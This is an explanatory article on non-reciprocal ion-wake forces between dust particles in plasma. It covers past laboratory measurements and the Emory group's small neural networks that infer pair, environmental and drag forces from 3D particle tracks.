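When the two particles are at equal heights, each is 0.329 millimetres from the other's wake, so the horizontal repulsion on each is the same, 6.70. Each particle's wake also pulls the other particle down with a force of 1.26, about 19% of the horizontal force.

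The imbalance also shrinks as the particles move apart horizontally. At a horizontal distance of 0.6 millimetres and a height difference of 0.15, the force is 0.84 on the lower particle and 1.06 on the upper one. The ratio drops from 1.9 to 1.3 because the particles are now at more similar distances from each other's wakes.

### How far the result depends on the chosen wake

The ratio of 1.9 depends heavily on the size and position of the wake, and research groups choose very different values. *Structure and dynamics of a glass-forming binary complex plasma with non-reciprocal interaction* (2018) placed a wake with a charge fraction of 0.2 only 0.04 millimetres below each particle. With that wake and everything else in the first example unchanged, the forces are 5.04 on the lower particle and 5.50 on the upper one, a difference of only 9%.

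The screening length matters much less. Raising it from 0.45 to 1 millimetre, which is at the low end of the range expected from electrons alone, strengthens both forces but lowers their ratio only from 1.9 to 1.8.

Treating the wake as a point charge is also unrealistic at short distances, because the force from a point grows without limit as a particle approaches it. A real wake is a cloud, so its pull should level off. If the two particles in the first example were only 0.15 millimetres apart horizontally, the lower one would be almost next to the upper one's wake, and the formula would give an attraction of 2.3 units on the lower particle and a repulsion of 12.9 units on the upper one.

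Yu and colleagues dealt with this in their test simulations with a cut-off. In the formula above, the wake's energy is proportional to Y = (λ/s)e^(−s/λ), which becomes infinite when s is zero. They replaced Y with Y/(1 + bY), which cannot exceed 1/b, and set b to 0.2. With the same cut-off in the first example, at the original 0.3 millimetres, the wake's pull on the lower particle drops by a quarter. The forces become 3.74 and 5.49, and their ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

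## Measurements of one-sided forces before the neural network

Experimenters had measured non-reciprocal forces between dust particles more than two decades before the Emory paper. The first clue came from plasma crystals with two or more layers, where the particles in one layer almost always sat directly above those in the next. They would not line up this way if they only repelled each other, so something was pulling the lower particles into place, most likely the ion wakes.

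### Pushing one particle with a laser

Light pushes on whatever it hits, so a focused laser beam can push one particle without pushing its neighbour. In 1998, Takahashi and colleagues used this method on a vertical chain of dust particles. According to *Measurement of the vertical nonuniformity of the plasma sheath* (Kong, Hyde and colleagues, 2009), when the laser pushed the upper particle sideways, the lower one moved as well, but pushing the lower particle sideways did not move the upper one.

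Melzer, Schweigert and Piel reported a similar test in 1999, with only two particles in the plasma. *Introduction to Colloidal (Dusty) Plasmas* (Melzer, 2016) gives their diameters as 3.47 and 4.81 micrometres. The larger particle was 2.7 times heavier, so it floated lower. Their heights were practically fixed, but both could move freely sideways. They settled one above the other when the laser was off.

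When the experimenters pushed the upper particle, the lower one followed and stayed almost directly underneath, but when they pushed the lower particle, the two separated. After they switched the laser off, the lower particle drifted back toward its old position. The upper particle did not move toward it, although the upper particle was lighter and an equal pull would have accelerated it 2.7 times as much. Just before the lower particle arrived, the upper one moved away.

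The experimenters also used the laser to measure the attraction. They first measured how hard the beam pushed on a single particle, then used the beam to hold the lower particle off to one side, where the push of the light balanced the attraction. Melzer describes the results by treating the upper particle's wake as a point charge. The best fit is a wake charge fraction of 0.8, with the charge about 0.4 millimetres above the lower particle.

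The particles carried about 2,200 and 5,900 electron charges. With these values, the formula gives a maximum sideways pull of about 6 femtonewtons (6 × 10⁻¹⁵ newtons), less than 1% of the lower particle's weight. The fraction of 0.8 is twice the one in the worked example above, but the two are not strictly comparable because Melzer's formula has no screening and no separate term for the direct repulsion. The fitted charge may partly compensate for these omissions.

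Melzer, Schweigert and Piel also switched the net force from attraction to repulsion and back by changing the gas pressure. Pressure affects the wake because ions lose speed when they collide with gas atoms. As in the worked example above, a modest change in the wake can be enough to reverse the sign of the net force.

### Colliding particles of different mass

The laser experiments measured the pull by holding a particle still against it. Hebner and Riley (2003), in *Measurement of attractive interactions produced by the ion wakefield in dusty plasmas*, instead let two particles of different mass drift slowly past each other. An electric field confined the particles to a trough, so they could move horizontally only along a line. Because the trough's force was well known, Hebner and Riley could work out the force between the particles from how they sped up and slowed down.

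The peak attraction was between 60 and 230 femtonewtons, depending on the conditions, and the peak repulsion was around 60. The earlier estimate of the unscreened repulsion between two particles half a millimetre apart was about 90 femtonewtons, so the wake's pull can match or exceed the direct force between dust particles.

Hebner and Riley also found, in the companion paper *Dynamic probe of dust wakefield interactions using constrained collisions*, that the attraction varies with distance quite differently from a screened Coulomb repulsion, so reversing the sign of the usual formula would not describe it.

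The pull also depends on the difference in height. Hebner, in *Structure of the ion wakefield in dusty plasmas*, reports that as the vertical spacing increased, the peak attraction became weaker but extended over a wider region. Simple geometry gives the same trend. If the wake is a point charge at a height d above the lower particle, and screening is negligible, the sideways pull at a horizontal distance x is proportional to

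x/(x² + d²)^(3/2)

This is largest when x is about 0.7d, and its peak value is proportional to 1/d². Doubling d therefore doubles the x at which the peak occurs and reduces the peak value to a quarter.

At the largest spacings Hebner measured, the lower particle came to rest to one side of the bottom of the trough, no longer beneath the upper particle. This suggests that repulsion was stronger than attraction near the aligned position.

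### Watching a pair jitter

A laser or a collision disturbs the pair, and a laser may disturb the plasma too. Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Determination of interaction between a dust particle pair in complex plasmas*, avoided this by filming two identical 8.89-micrometre particles, one above the other, for 30 seconds at 250 frames per second. Random collisions with gas atoms kept them moving slightly. If x₁ and x₂ are the small horizontal displacements of the upper and lower particle, their accelerations are

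a₁ = −ω₁²x₁ − D₂₁(x₁ − x₂)

a₂ = −ω₂²x₂ − D₁₂(x₂ − x₁)

The terms with ω₁ and ω₂ describe the confining electric field. D₂₁ is the strength of the lower particle's effect on the upper one, and D₁₂ is the strength of the upper particle's effect on the lower one. Positive values mean horizontal attraction, and negative values mean horizontal repulsion.

Two linked oscillators have two basic patterns of motion, each with its own frequency. Qiao and colleagues found that the two particles swung in the same direction in both patterns. Because the particles were identical, equal and opposite forces would have made them swing in opposite directions in one of the patterns. The lower particle moved 1.06 times as far as the upper one in the slower pattern and 4.47 times as far in the faster one. In this model, the product of those two numbers, about 4.7, is the ratio of the two interaction strengths.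 Since the particles swung in the same direction in both patterns, one interaction must be an attraction and the other a repulsion.

At a radio-frequency power of 5.5 watts, D₁₂ was 7,984 per second squared and D₂₁ was −1,676. If the lower particle is 0.01 millimetres to the right of the upper one, both accelerate to the left, the lower at 80 millimetres per second squared and the upper at 17. *Non-perturbative experiments on plasma-mediated particle interaction and the ion wake potential* (Qiao, Ding and colleagues, 2018), a fuller account of the experiment, reports that a ratio of about 5 between the two accelerations agrees with simulations under similar conditions.

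The vertical forces are less settled. Kong and colleagues raised pairs of particles of the same kind by changing the electrode's voltage, let them drop back, and analysed the oscillations that followed. The two particles repelled each other vertically, and the lower one pushed more than 1.5 times as hard as the upper one. Kong and colleagues estimated the error at 20% or more.

Qiao and colleagues, at the same university, got the opposite result, with the upper particle's effect 2.6 times stronger than the lower particle's. They attribute this to a wake that stretches into a long tail. Any positive charge below the lower particle would pull it down, adding to the upper particle's repulsion. The two experiments confined the dust differently, and their gas pressures differed by more than a factor of two, so the results may not directly conflict. Both analyses also measure how steeply the force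 changes with distance, and a steeper force is not always stronger.

### Colliding particles at the same height

In 2000, a collision experiment by Konopka, Morfill and Ratke gave an answer that looks very different. *Determination of the Interaction Potential of Microspheres in a Plasma* describes two identical spheres floating inside a copper ring on the electrode. The ring's electric field acted like a shallow bowl. One sphere rested in the middle, while a wire drew the other away from the middle and released it, so it moved back and collided head-on with the first.

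The calculation keeps track of energy. Let x be the distance between the spheres, v the rate at which it changes, and m the mass of each sphere. The energy V of the force between them is then

V(x) = C − ¼mv² − ¼mω₀²x² − ½mβ∫v²dt

C is a constant, and the other terms are the energy of the spheres' relative motion, the energy stored in the bowl and the energy lost to gas drag. The frequency ω₀ describes how steep the bowl is, and β the strength of the drag. The experimenters got everything on the right except C from the video, so they did not need to know the plasma's properties beforehand.

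The result closely matched a screened Coulomb force, with no sign of attraction. The spheres were 8.9 micrometres across. Melzer gives their fitted charge and the screening length as 13,900 electron charges and 0.34 millimetres at a high discharge voltage, and 17,100 electron charges and 0.78 millimetres at a low one. Konopka's simulation of the collision, which used the fitted values, closely reproduced the measured distances.

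This does not contradict the laser tests, because Konopka's experiment could not have revealed an imbalance. When the particles are at the same height, the non-reciprocal part of the force points straight down, and Konopka analysed only horizontal motion.

The analysis would also have hidden a horizontal imbalance in the forces. V describes only how the distance between the spheres changes, and for equal masses the non-reciprocal part of the force affects only the motion of their centre of mass. Konopka used that motion to find the steepness of the bowl and the drag, assuming that the forces between the spheres summed to zero. This holds at equal heights but would fail at different heights.

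The wakes still affect the result. In the worked example above, they reduce the horizontal repulsion at equal heights by about 30%. Adjusting the two fitted numbers of a screened Coulomb curve can account for much of this reduction, so Konopka calls the charge an effective one. *Experiments on particle-particle interactions in dusty plasma crystals* reports both a screened repulsion between particles in the same horizontal plane and a non-reciprocal net attraction between particles at different heights.

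### Reversing the electric field

If a one-way flow of ions makes the forces unequal, a flow that keeps reversing should make them equal again. This is hard to test on the ground, where the steady field that holds up the dust also drives the ions down. In orbit, the dust can float in the middle of the plasma, away from the sheath. The Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics (MPE) first produced such a plasma with an alternating field on the International Space Station, in the PK-3 Plus experiment.

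Its successor, the PK-4 experiment mentioned above, uses a glass tube 3 centimetres wide with an electrode at each end. Matthews, Vermillion and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of ionization waves on dust chain formation in a DC discharge*, explain that the electrodes typically swap polarity at 100 to 500 hertz. The ions respond within microseconds, but the dust is far too heavy to follow each reversal. Over time, it therefore responds to an average wake that is the same on both sides of each particle. Matthews and colleagues give the energy of a pair as

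W = (Q²/4πε₀)[e^(−r/λ)/r − 0.43M_t²λ²(3cos²θ − 1)/r³]

Q is the charge on each particle, r is the distance between them, λ is the screening length, and θ is the angle between the ion flow and the line joining the particles. M_t is the ions' drift speed divided by their random thermal speed, rather than by the sound speed. The first term is the usual screened repulsion, and the second comes from the wakes.

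Swapping the particles reverses the sign of cos θ but leaves its square unchanged, so the energy stays the same. The forces derived from it are equal and opposite. The wakes still lower the energy of particles lined up along the field and raise it for particles side by side, so the dust tends to form strings. *Three-dimensional structure of a string-fluid complex plasma* (2020) compares this to fluids in which an electric field polarises suspended particles and links them into chains. In the plasma, the field polarises the ion clouds instead.

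*Phase transition in electrorheological plasmas* (Dietz, Budak and colleagues, 2021) compared alternating and steady fields on aircraft flights that provide brief weightlessness. The strings faded as the alternating field was gradually turned into a steady one, and vanished when the field was fully steady. Vertical pairs do form in the steady flow above an electrode, but there gravity and the sheath's field hold each particle near its own height.

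These experiments support the wake explanation, but they show how the dust arranges itself, not the force on each particle. The reciprocity of the forces is inferred from the symmetry of the average wake. The formula is also approximate. Based on the estimated average ion speed in PK-4, Matthews and colleagues would not have expected the long chains that appear there. Their simulations suggest that brief waves of ionisation, which drive the ions much faster, help form the chains.

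### Unequal particles at many distances

The earlier methods could not easily vary the height difference between particles on its own. A particle's mass and charge largely determine where it floats, so changing the height difference means choosing different particles or altering the plasma. Qiao and colleagues increased the height difference from 0.18 to 0.62 millimetres by reducing the power from about 10 to 1.8 watts. But the screening length also rose, from 0.24 to 0.37 millimetres, and the charge and ion speed changed, so they compared forces at each power and did not try to map the force around a particle.

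Their method also works only for tiny displacements, because it assumes the force varies linearly with displacement near the resting position. The constrained collisions covered a wider range of distances, but only for one pair at a time. A group of 18 unequal particles has 153 pairs, and so 306 separate forces, all acting at once along with drag and the confining field.

Shu and colleagues write that experimenters had already measured the non-reciprocity, but that machine learning only recently revealed how it depends on the particles' separation. This slightly understates the work of Hebner and Riley, who had traced how the pull changes with distance for particular pairs. But none of these earlier experiments gave the force in both directions between individual particles of different sizes across a range of horizontal distances and heights.

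## How the Emory network separates the pair force from other forces

A video of the Emory dust shows only the combined effect of all the forces on each particle. Yu and colleagues separated the forces by training three small neural networks together, one each for the pair force, the environmental force and gas drag. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. With enough weights, it can approximate almost any smooth curve. Training adjusted the weights until the three forces added up to the acceleration measured from the video.

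### Tracking the dust in three dimensions

Burton's laboratory used to light the dust with a fixed horizontal sheet of laser light about 0.13 millimetres thick. Particles that bobbed out of the sheet disappeared from view, and the fastest ones were the hardest to follow. Yu built a tracking system that sweeps the sheet up and down. A motor tilts a mirror half a metre from the dust to move the sheet through about 4 millimetres 200 times a second. A camera above the chamber takes 8,000 pictures a second.

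Each sweep therefore produces 40 pictures of horizontal slices of the dust, about a tenth of a millimetre apart. A particle's place in the picture gives its horizontal position, and the slices in which it lights up give its height. To measure the height of the sheet of light at each moment, Yu stood a triangle of stiff paper in its path. The length of the bright line across the triangle showed the height.

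Yu and colleagues give the resolution as 0.05 millimetres horizontally and 0.1 millimetres vertically. Software joins the positions into tracks with 200 points per second for each particle. Unlike the lasers in the older experiments, this one is used only to see the dust, and it exerts a negligible net force on a particle.

The five experiments used argon at 0.75 to 1.20 pascals and the three sizes of plastic sphere already described. A magnet 7.5 centimetres wide, with an uneven field, makes the ions swirl, and the ions drag the dust around with them.

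### Why the dust has to keep moving

If the particles settled into a crystal, each pair would stay at nearly the same distance, and the video would give only one point on the curve of force against distance. Yu and colleagues found that they needed about nine particles to keep them moving relative to one another, because smaller groups tended to form crystals that rotated as a whole.

Irregular motion lets the network separate the pair force from other forces, because particles pass the same place at different speeds and each pair interacts at different distances and heights. When the particles only rotate, the distances between them stay fixed and each particle's velocity depends only on its position. A drag force proportional to velocity would then look the same as an environmental force that varies with position.

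### The equation and its three networks

The model starts from Newton's second law, with every force divided by the mass of the particle it acts on. The horizontal acceleration of particle i is

a_i = Σ f_ij n_ij + e_i − γ_i v_i

The sum Σ runs over all the other particles j. The reduced pair force f_ij is a single number, positive for repulsion, and n_ij is the horizontal direction from j to i. The reduced environmental force is e_i, the particle's horizontal velocity is v_i, and γ_i is its drag coefficient. Each of the three terms has its own network:

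| Network | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair force | Horizontal distance between i and j, both heights, both size labels | f_ij multiplied by the distance |
| Environmental force | Horizontal position, height and size label of i | Two horizontal components of e_i |
| Drag | Size label of i | γ_i |

The networks can separate the forces because they receive different inputs. The pair network receives only the distance between two particles, so it cannot represent a force that depends on where the pair is in the chamber. The environmental network receives no information about neighbouring particles. Neither network receives a velocity, so the third term has to account for drag.

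The equation therefore requires the pair force to lie along the horizontal line between the particles and to stay the same when both particles move sideways together. The force can change when they move up or down together, as it should in a sheath where the charge varies with height. The equation also assumes that a third particle does not alter the force between the other two, which theory suggests is a good first approximation.

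The model does not assume Newton's third law. To find the force on j due to i, it uses the same pair network but swaps the two heights and the two size labels, so the result can differ from the force on i due to j. If the two particles have the same label and height, swapping the inputs changes nothing, so the network has to return equal forces, as Yu points out. Theory also predicts equal horizontal forces in that case, but the model's agreement is not evidence for the theory.

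The pair network outputs the force multiplied by the distance, rather than the force itself, because this product rises less steeply as two particles approach each other. Using it also avoids calculating a square root for every pair.

### Average height as a label for size

The networks need a label that distinguishes large particles from small ones. Mass would be the ideal label, but the individual masses were not known. Yu and colleagues instead used each particle's average height over the whole experiment, because heavier particles float lower. In the 15-particle experiment, two small particles had average heights of 0.234 and 0.232 millimetres relative to a reference level, and two large ones had average heights of −0.150 and −0.161 millimetres.

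The label does not include the particle's mass. During training, the networks learn how the forces change with the label, and the mass is later inferred from those forces. The approach only requires that particles with similar average heights behave similarly.

One pair network describes all 210 forces in a group of 15 particles, so what it learns from one small and one large particle also helps it describe other pairs of similar sizes. If each force had a separate network, each network would have to learn from a single pair.

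The network takes a particle's current height and its average height as separate inputs. A large particle that has bobbed upward can be level with a small one, so the network needs the average height to distinguish their sizes.

### About 3,300 weights

Each network passes its inputs through layers of units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The pair network has three layers of 32 units, the environmental network has three layers of 16, and the drag network has two layers of 16.

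The pair network has 2,337 parameters. Its first layer has 5 × 32 weights for the five inputs and 32 biases, or 192 parameters. Each of the next two layers has 32 × 32 weights and 32 biases, or 1,056 parameters, and the output layer has 33. The same calculation gives 658 for the environmental network and 321 for the drag network, so the three networks have 3,316 parameters altogether.

The networks are tiny by the standards of modern AI, and they are not language models. They started with random weights and learned only from the particle tracks. Emory News contrasts the approach with ChatGPT, and Nemenman explains there that the physicists needed a design that could learn from a small amount of data.

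The 15-particle experiment lasted 49.4 seconds, which gives nearly 300,000 horizontal acceleration values when counted frame by frame. But each value comes from a stretch of track 0.08 seconds long, so neighbouring values overlap heavily. Only about 18,500 come from stretches that do not overlap, which is still more than five times the number of weights in the network.

Training takes two to three hours on a desktop computer. The exact design does not seem to matter much. Yu first tried 64 units per layer in the pair network and found that 32 worked as well. In the other two networks, a typing error led him to use a different type of curve from the one he intended. He noticed after training several models and kept it because it performed just as well. Changes of this kind shifted R² by only about 0.001.

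### Finding accelerations in noisy tracks

The camera measures positions, but the equation needs accelerations. The obvious way to get an acceleration is from three positions in a row:

a ≈ [x(t + Δ) − 2x(t) + x(t − Δ)]/Δ²

Here Δ is the time between positions, 0.005 seconds, so dividing by Δ² multiplies any error by 40,000. If the position errors are typically 0.005 millimetres, the value Yu used for simulated data, the acceleration is typically wrong by about 490 millimetres per second squared. The unscreened repulsion between two particles half a millimetre apart, calculated earlier, would accelerate a 9.46-micrometre sphere at only about 140 millimetres per second squared.

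Yu and colleagues avoided this with a method called the weak form. They multiply the acceleration by a smooth bump-shaped function w(t) and add up the result over a short window of time. A simple example of such a function is w = (1 − t²)², for t between −1 and 1. Both w and its slope are zero at the ends of the window. Integrating by parts twice then gives

∫ẍw dt = ∫xẅ dt

The two dots mean a second derivative with respect to time, which applies to the noisy track x on the left and to w on the right. The physicists chose the formula for w, so they can calculate ẅ exactly. The right-hand side is just a weighted average of measured positions. They can replace the velocity in the drag term in the same way, with one integration by parts instead of two.

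The window in the experiments is 16 time steps, or 0.08 seconds. With the same position error of 0.005 millimetres, the error in the averaged acceleration is about 5 millimetres per second squared, roughly 90 times smaller than before. Yu and colleagues report that the method improved R² dramatically and describe it as a necessary part of the work.

Training compares this averaged acceleration with the forces from the networks. The model calculates the forces at each moment in the window, using the particles' actual positions and heights, and averages them with the same function w. The smoothing therefore affects both sides of the comparison equally.

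Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the two sides. Small differences are squared, as in an ordinary least-squares fit, but large ones count only in proportion to their size. This gives a single bad position, for instance where the software confused two particles, less influence on the result.

The averaging also explains why the model covers only horizontal forces. The particles bob up and down about 25 times a second, so the averaging window spans two full cycles. Upward and downward accelerations nearly cancel, leaving about 3% of the original signal. Horizontal motion is much slower. In the simulation Yu built to resemble the experiments, the particles swing sideways in the confining field about 3.4 times a second, and the averaging removes only about 5% of an oscillation at that rate. Learning the vertical forces would require faster scanning.

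### What "more than 99% accuracy" means

Yu and colleagues tested the model with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided each experiment into ten consecutive parts and trained ten versions of the model, each on nine of the parts. They then tested each version on the part left out of its training. In the 15-particle experiment, each test covered 4.94 seconds of motion.

The R² values below are averages over the ten tests. The spread is the standard deviation of a particle's position, averaged over all the particles. The last column is calculated from R².

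| Particles | Gas pressure (Pa) | Vertical spread (mm) | Horizontal spread (mm) | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.060 | 0.96 | 0.9949 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 0.9921 | 8.9% |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.082 | 1.14 | 0.9912 | 9.4% |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 2.24 | 0.9919 | 9.0% |
| 18 | 1.20 | 0.033 | 1.38 | 0.9963 | 6.1% |

These values are the source of Nemenman's statement that the model is more than 99% accurate. But R² compares squares:

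R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(mean squared acceleration)

If R² is 0.99, the mean squared error is 1% of the mean squared acceleration. Taking the square root gives a typical error of 10% of the typical acceleration. Yu and colleagues make the same conversion in their supplementary material. The fit is still very good for noisy experimental data, but few readers of "99% accuracy" would expect errors that large.

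R² also measures only how well the model predicts the total acceleration, and the non-reciprocal part of the pair force may contribute little to that total. In Yu's simulation, the confining field accelerates a particle 1 millimetre from the centre at about 450 millimetres per second squared. In the worked example earlier, the non-reciprocal part of the force accelerated the pair's centre of mass at 44 millimetres per second squared. If those figures were typical, leaving the non-reciprocal part out of a model would lower its R² by only about 0.01.

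The error in the force curves can be smaller than the 10% error in each prediction, because the networks learn from thousands of moments and random errors partly average out. A systematic error would not average out, and the paper's error bars do not include it. They show only how much the ten versions of the model differ.

The 18-particle experiment has the highest R², but its particles moved least vertically. The height difference within each pair hardly changed, so those tracks contain less information about how the force depends on height. A more direct test of non-reciprocity would be to train a second model in which the forces in each pair must be equal and opposite, and see how much worse it fits.

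Cross-validation guards against a model that memorises its training data. It also shows that the plasma did not drift much during an experiment. But the unseen parts contain the same particles in the same plasma, so the test does not show how well a trained model would work on a new group of particles.

### How a good total can hide wrong parts

Yu begins his thesis by warning that a model can make accurate predictions and still be wrong. Ancient astronomers described the planets' motion with epicycles, circles whose centres move around larger circles. Their model fitted the observed motion very well, although it put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

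Three networks that only have to produce the right total force could divide it incorrectly among themselves. If every particle pulled on every other with a force proportional to the distance between them, the total pull on each particle would point toward the centre of the group and grow in proportion to its distance from that centre. As long as the centre stayed still, this would look exactly like a bowl-shaped confining field, so the pair network could take over part of the environmental force, or the other way round, without changing the fit. Only movement of the group's centre would reveal the mistake.

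Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a high R² does not prove that each part of the model is correct. They kept the inputs of the three networks as few and as separate as they could, which limits how much one network can fit a force that belongs to another but cannot rule it out. Their main check is to calculate each particle's mass in two ways, once from the drag and once from the pair forces.

### Mass from drag and mass from pair forces

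The drag calculation uses Epstein's law, a formula from 1924 for a small sphere moving through thin gas. For these particles in argon it is

γ = 12.2P/d

P is the gas pressure in pascals, d is the diameter in micrometres, and γ is the drag coefficient in inverse seconds. At 1 pascal, γ should be 0.95 for a 12.8-micrometre sphere and 1.5 for an 8-micrometre sphere. Yu and colleagues inferred the diameter from the learned γ, then calculated the mass from the density of the plastic. Because mass depends on the cube of the diameter, a 5% error in γ causes an error of about 15% in the mass.

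The second calculation uses pairs at the same height, where the ratio of the two reduced forces should give the ratio of the masses. In practice, Yu and colleagues fitted the screened Coulomb formula to all the pairs in an experiment at once, at distances from 0.3 to 1.2 millimetres. The fit adjusts a mass, a charge and a screening length for each particle.

But the fit can determine the masses only relative to one another. The reduced force depends on the product of two charges divided by a mass, so dividing every mass by four and every charge by two leaves it unchanged. Yu and colleagues therefore had to set the scale by requiring the largest spheres to have an average mass of 1.65 nanograms, the manufacturer's value.

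The Emory researchers plotted the two masses against each other for every particle in all five experiments, and the points lay close to the line where the masses are equal. They call the agreement excellent and add that the masses also match particle sizes measured with a microscope.

### How independent the mass check is

The manufacturer's value sets only the overall scale of the masses from the pair forces, and the fit determines the ratios between large and small particles. The masses from drag do not use the 1.65-nanogram value, but they do rely on the gas pressure, the density of the plastic and Epstein's law. Comparing the ratios therefore checks the pair network against the drag network, and comparing the overall scale checks the drag network against the manufacturer's value.

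The two networks are not fully independent, since they trained together on the same tracks and used the same size labels. But the training did not reward them for giving matching masses. If the pair network had learned part of another force, there is no obvious reason why the ratios would be right.

The check is also more sensitive than R². Drag decelerates a 12.8-micrometre sphere moving at 20 millimetres per second in argon at 1 pascal by about 19 millimetres per second squared. This is small next to the 450 from the confining field in the simulation, so a badly wrong drag coefficient would barely affect R² but would give a badly wrong mass. The agreement suggests that the model can pick out a force even smaller than the non-reciprocal part in the worked example.

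The mass calculation uses only pairs at equal heights and assumes that their horizontal forces are equal and opposite, so this check does not directly test the non-reciprocal force. The pair network could pass it and still be wrong about how the force changes when one particle is higher than the other. Yu and colleagues also tested the whole procedure on simulated dust, where the non-reciprocal forces were known.

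### A further check from the vertical motion

Yu adds another check in his thesis, based on the bobbing that the model does not try to explain. At a particle's average height, the electric force balances its weight, so qE = mg. The frequency of the bobbing depends on how quickly the electric force changes with height:

mω² = −(q′E + qE′)

Here ω is 2π times the number of bobs per second, and a prime means the rate of change with height. The mass m and the charge q come from the pair forces, and repeating the fit at different heights gives q′. The two equations then give the field E and its slope E′ at the height of each particle.

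Particles of different sizes float at different heights, so their values of E together show how the field in the sheath changes with height. The slope of E against height should match the values of E′. Yu plotted both and found that they agreed, which he considers strong evidence that the model has learned real physics and can do more than predict motion.

The training never used the bobbing frequencies, so they are new information. But like the fit for the masses, this check can't determine absolute masses or charges. Multiplying every mass by four and every charge by two would double both E and E′, so they would still match. The check supports only the relative masses and charges, and how the charge changes with height.

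### Methods that treat particles as identical

Yu and colleagues compare their method with two others that learn forces from particle tracks. One is a 2024 graph neural network, which represents particles as points joined by links. The other is underdamped Langevin inference, a 2020 statistical method for particles constantly jostled by random forces. Both treat all the particles as identical and find one average force law. Yu and colleagues say they know of no other force-inference method that treats particles as individuals.

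Averaging over the Emory dust particles would combine spheres whose masses differ by a factor of four, and it could also remove the non-reciprocity being studied. If all particles are identical and the force depends only on distance, swapping two particles changes nothing, so the forces on them must be equal and opposite. A method that assumes identical particles could find non-reciprocal forces only if it took the particles' heights into account.

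Another common approach is to give the computer a list of possible terms, such as x, x² and xy, and have it choose the few that best describe the data. Yu notes that this works very well on simulated systems whose true equations contain only terms on the list. For dust in a sheath, nobody knows which terms to list. A neural network does not need a list, but it does not produce a formula either, so the physicists had to fit the screened Coulomb formula to its output to get charges and screening lengths.

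### Larger groups and the DustNET proposal

Treating particles as individuals makes large groups harder to study. The training time grows with the square of the number of particles, because the number of pairs does. At that rate, training on the 2,000 particles Burton hopes to study would take several years on the same desktop computer. Ignoring pairs of particles that are far apart would make the time grow only in proportion to the number of particles and cut it to a couple of weeks, with some loss of accuracy.

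Yu and colleagues consider tracking the bigger obstacle. A particle's size label is its average height over the whole experiment, so the software must follow each particle from beginning to end. If it confuses a large particle with a small one when they pass each other, both labels are wrong.

In March 2026, Burton and Nemenman joined 30 other researchers in proposing a shared collection of data for the field. *DustNET* (Wang, Burton and colleagues, 2026) models the collection on ImageNet, whose more than 14 million labelled pictures helped computer vision advance in the 2010s. DustNET would combine experiments, computer simulations and AI-generated data. Research groups could train and compare their models on the same data. The proposal also covers neural networks for tracking particles, which could help with the problem of confused labels.

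Sharing particle tracks would benefit force measurements mainly by letting groups test their methods on dust from other laboratories, with different plasmas and cameras. The Emory group trained its models separately for each of five experiments in a single chamber. Two groups analysing the same tracks could also check whether their methods give the same pair force.

Forces are harder to label than pictures because nobody can tell what force acts between two dust particles by watching a video of them. The forces in a simulation are known, but they are only the ones the programmer put in. A benchmark for real dust would still need indirect checks, such as comparing masses.

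Wang and colleagues also discuss enlarging a limited set of labelled images by rotating, flipping or cropping them, but warn that such methods often miss subtle quantitative differences in scientific images. Flipping would be a particular problem for side views of dust in a sheath, because turning the picture upside down would put the wake above its particle and reverse the imbalance between the upper and lower particles.

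## The pair force the network learned

The pair network that Yu and colleagues trained gives unequal forces for two almost identical dust particles at different heights. In the 15-particle experiment, the repulsive force on the upper particle is about twice that on the lower one when they are close together. When the height difference is larger, the force on the lower particle is attractive instead.

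### A function instead of a formula

In Emory News, Nemenman says the physicists now have "a precise approximation" for these forces. The approximation is the pair network itself, a function of five inputs:

f_ij = g(ρ, z_i, z_j, s_i, s_j)/ρ

Here f_ij is the reduced force on particle i due to particle j, g is the network's output, and ρ is the horizontal distance between the particles. Their heights are z_i and z_j, and their size labels are s_i and s_j.

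The weights determine g, but no single weight corresponds to a charge, a screening length or the strength of a wake. The ten versions of the model from the cross-validation have different weights, and they describe the same law only to the extent that they return the same forces for the same inputs.

To see what the network has learned, the physicists choose two particles and two heights, then calculate the force on one particle at a series of distances. They swap the heights and labels to get the force on the other. The real particles never held such an arrangement for long, because they were bobbing 25 times a second. The network also outputs a force for arrangements that no pair came near, so Yu and colleagues limit their claim to positions that appear in the data.

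The error bars on the curves show only how much the ten versions differ. The training sets of any two versions had 80% of the experiment's data in common, so the versions probably share errors that the bars don't include.

*Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* instead uses simulated data to look for an explicit formula, which is easier to compare with theory or put into another simulation. But the method finds a potential that depends only on the particles' relative positions, and such a potential cannot give non-reciprocal forces. The paper suggests that an extension based on the theory of Ivlev and colleagues might handle them.

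Yu and colleagues have published their tracks and code, so other physicists can retrain the model and plot curves for other pairs and heights. The curves below all come from the 15-particle experiment.

### Unequal forces below 0.6 millimetres

The main comparison uses two small particles, numbered 1 and 2, with average heights of 0.234 and 0.232 millimetres. In the same experiment, a particle with 2.6 times the mass of particle 1 floated about 0.29 millimetres lower. At that rate, the 0.002-millimetre difference between particles 1 and 2 means that their masses differ by less than 1%. The ratio of their reduced forces is therefore almost the same as the ratio of the forces themselves.

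Yu and colleagues set particle 1 at a height of 0.15 millimetres and particle 2 at 0.30. The particles repel each other unequally, and the difference is clear when they are less than 0.6 millimetres apart horizontally. At the shortest distance, the repulsion on the upper particle is about twice that on the lower one.

If two particles exert forces of 2 units and 1 unit on each other, the reciprocal part is 1.5 units and the non-reciprocal part is 0.5 units, so Δ, the ratio of the non-reciprocal part to the reciprocal part, is one-third.

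The imbalance may continue beyond 0.6 millimetres. Both forces weaken with distance, and the difference between them can shrink even faster. In the point-charge example, which had the same height difference, the difference between the forces was 11 times smaller at 0.6 millimetres than at 0.3, although the force on the upper particle was still 1.3 times that on the lower one. Such a small difference is easy to miss on a graph scaled to include the large forces at close range.

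### Leading and trailing particles

When Yu and colleagues then doubled the height difference, with particle 1 at 0.05 millimetres and particle 2 at 0.35, the force on the lower particle became an attraction. This fits the point-charge example, where a slightly stronger wake would have produced an attraction at the same height difference.

Nemenman describes this attraction in Emory News, calling the upper particle the leading one and the lower particle the trailing one. He adds that the trailing particle "always repels" the leading one.

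The attraction he describes matches the curves for a height difference of 0.30 millimetres but not those for 0.15 millimetres, where the particles repel each other and the upper one exerts the weaker force.

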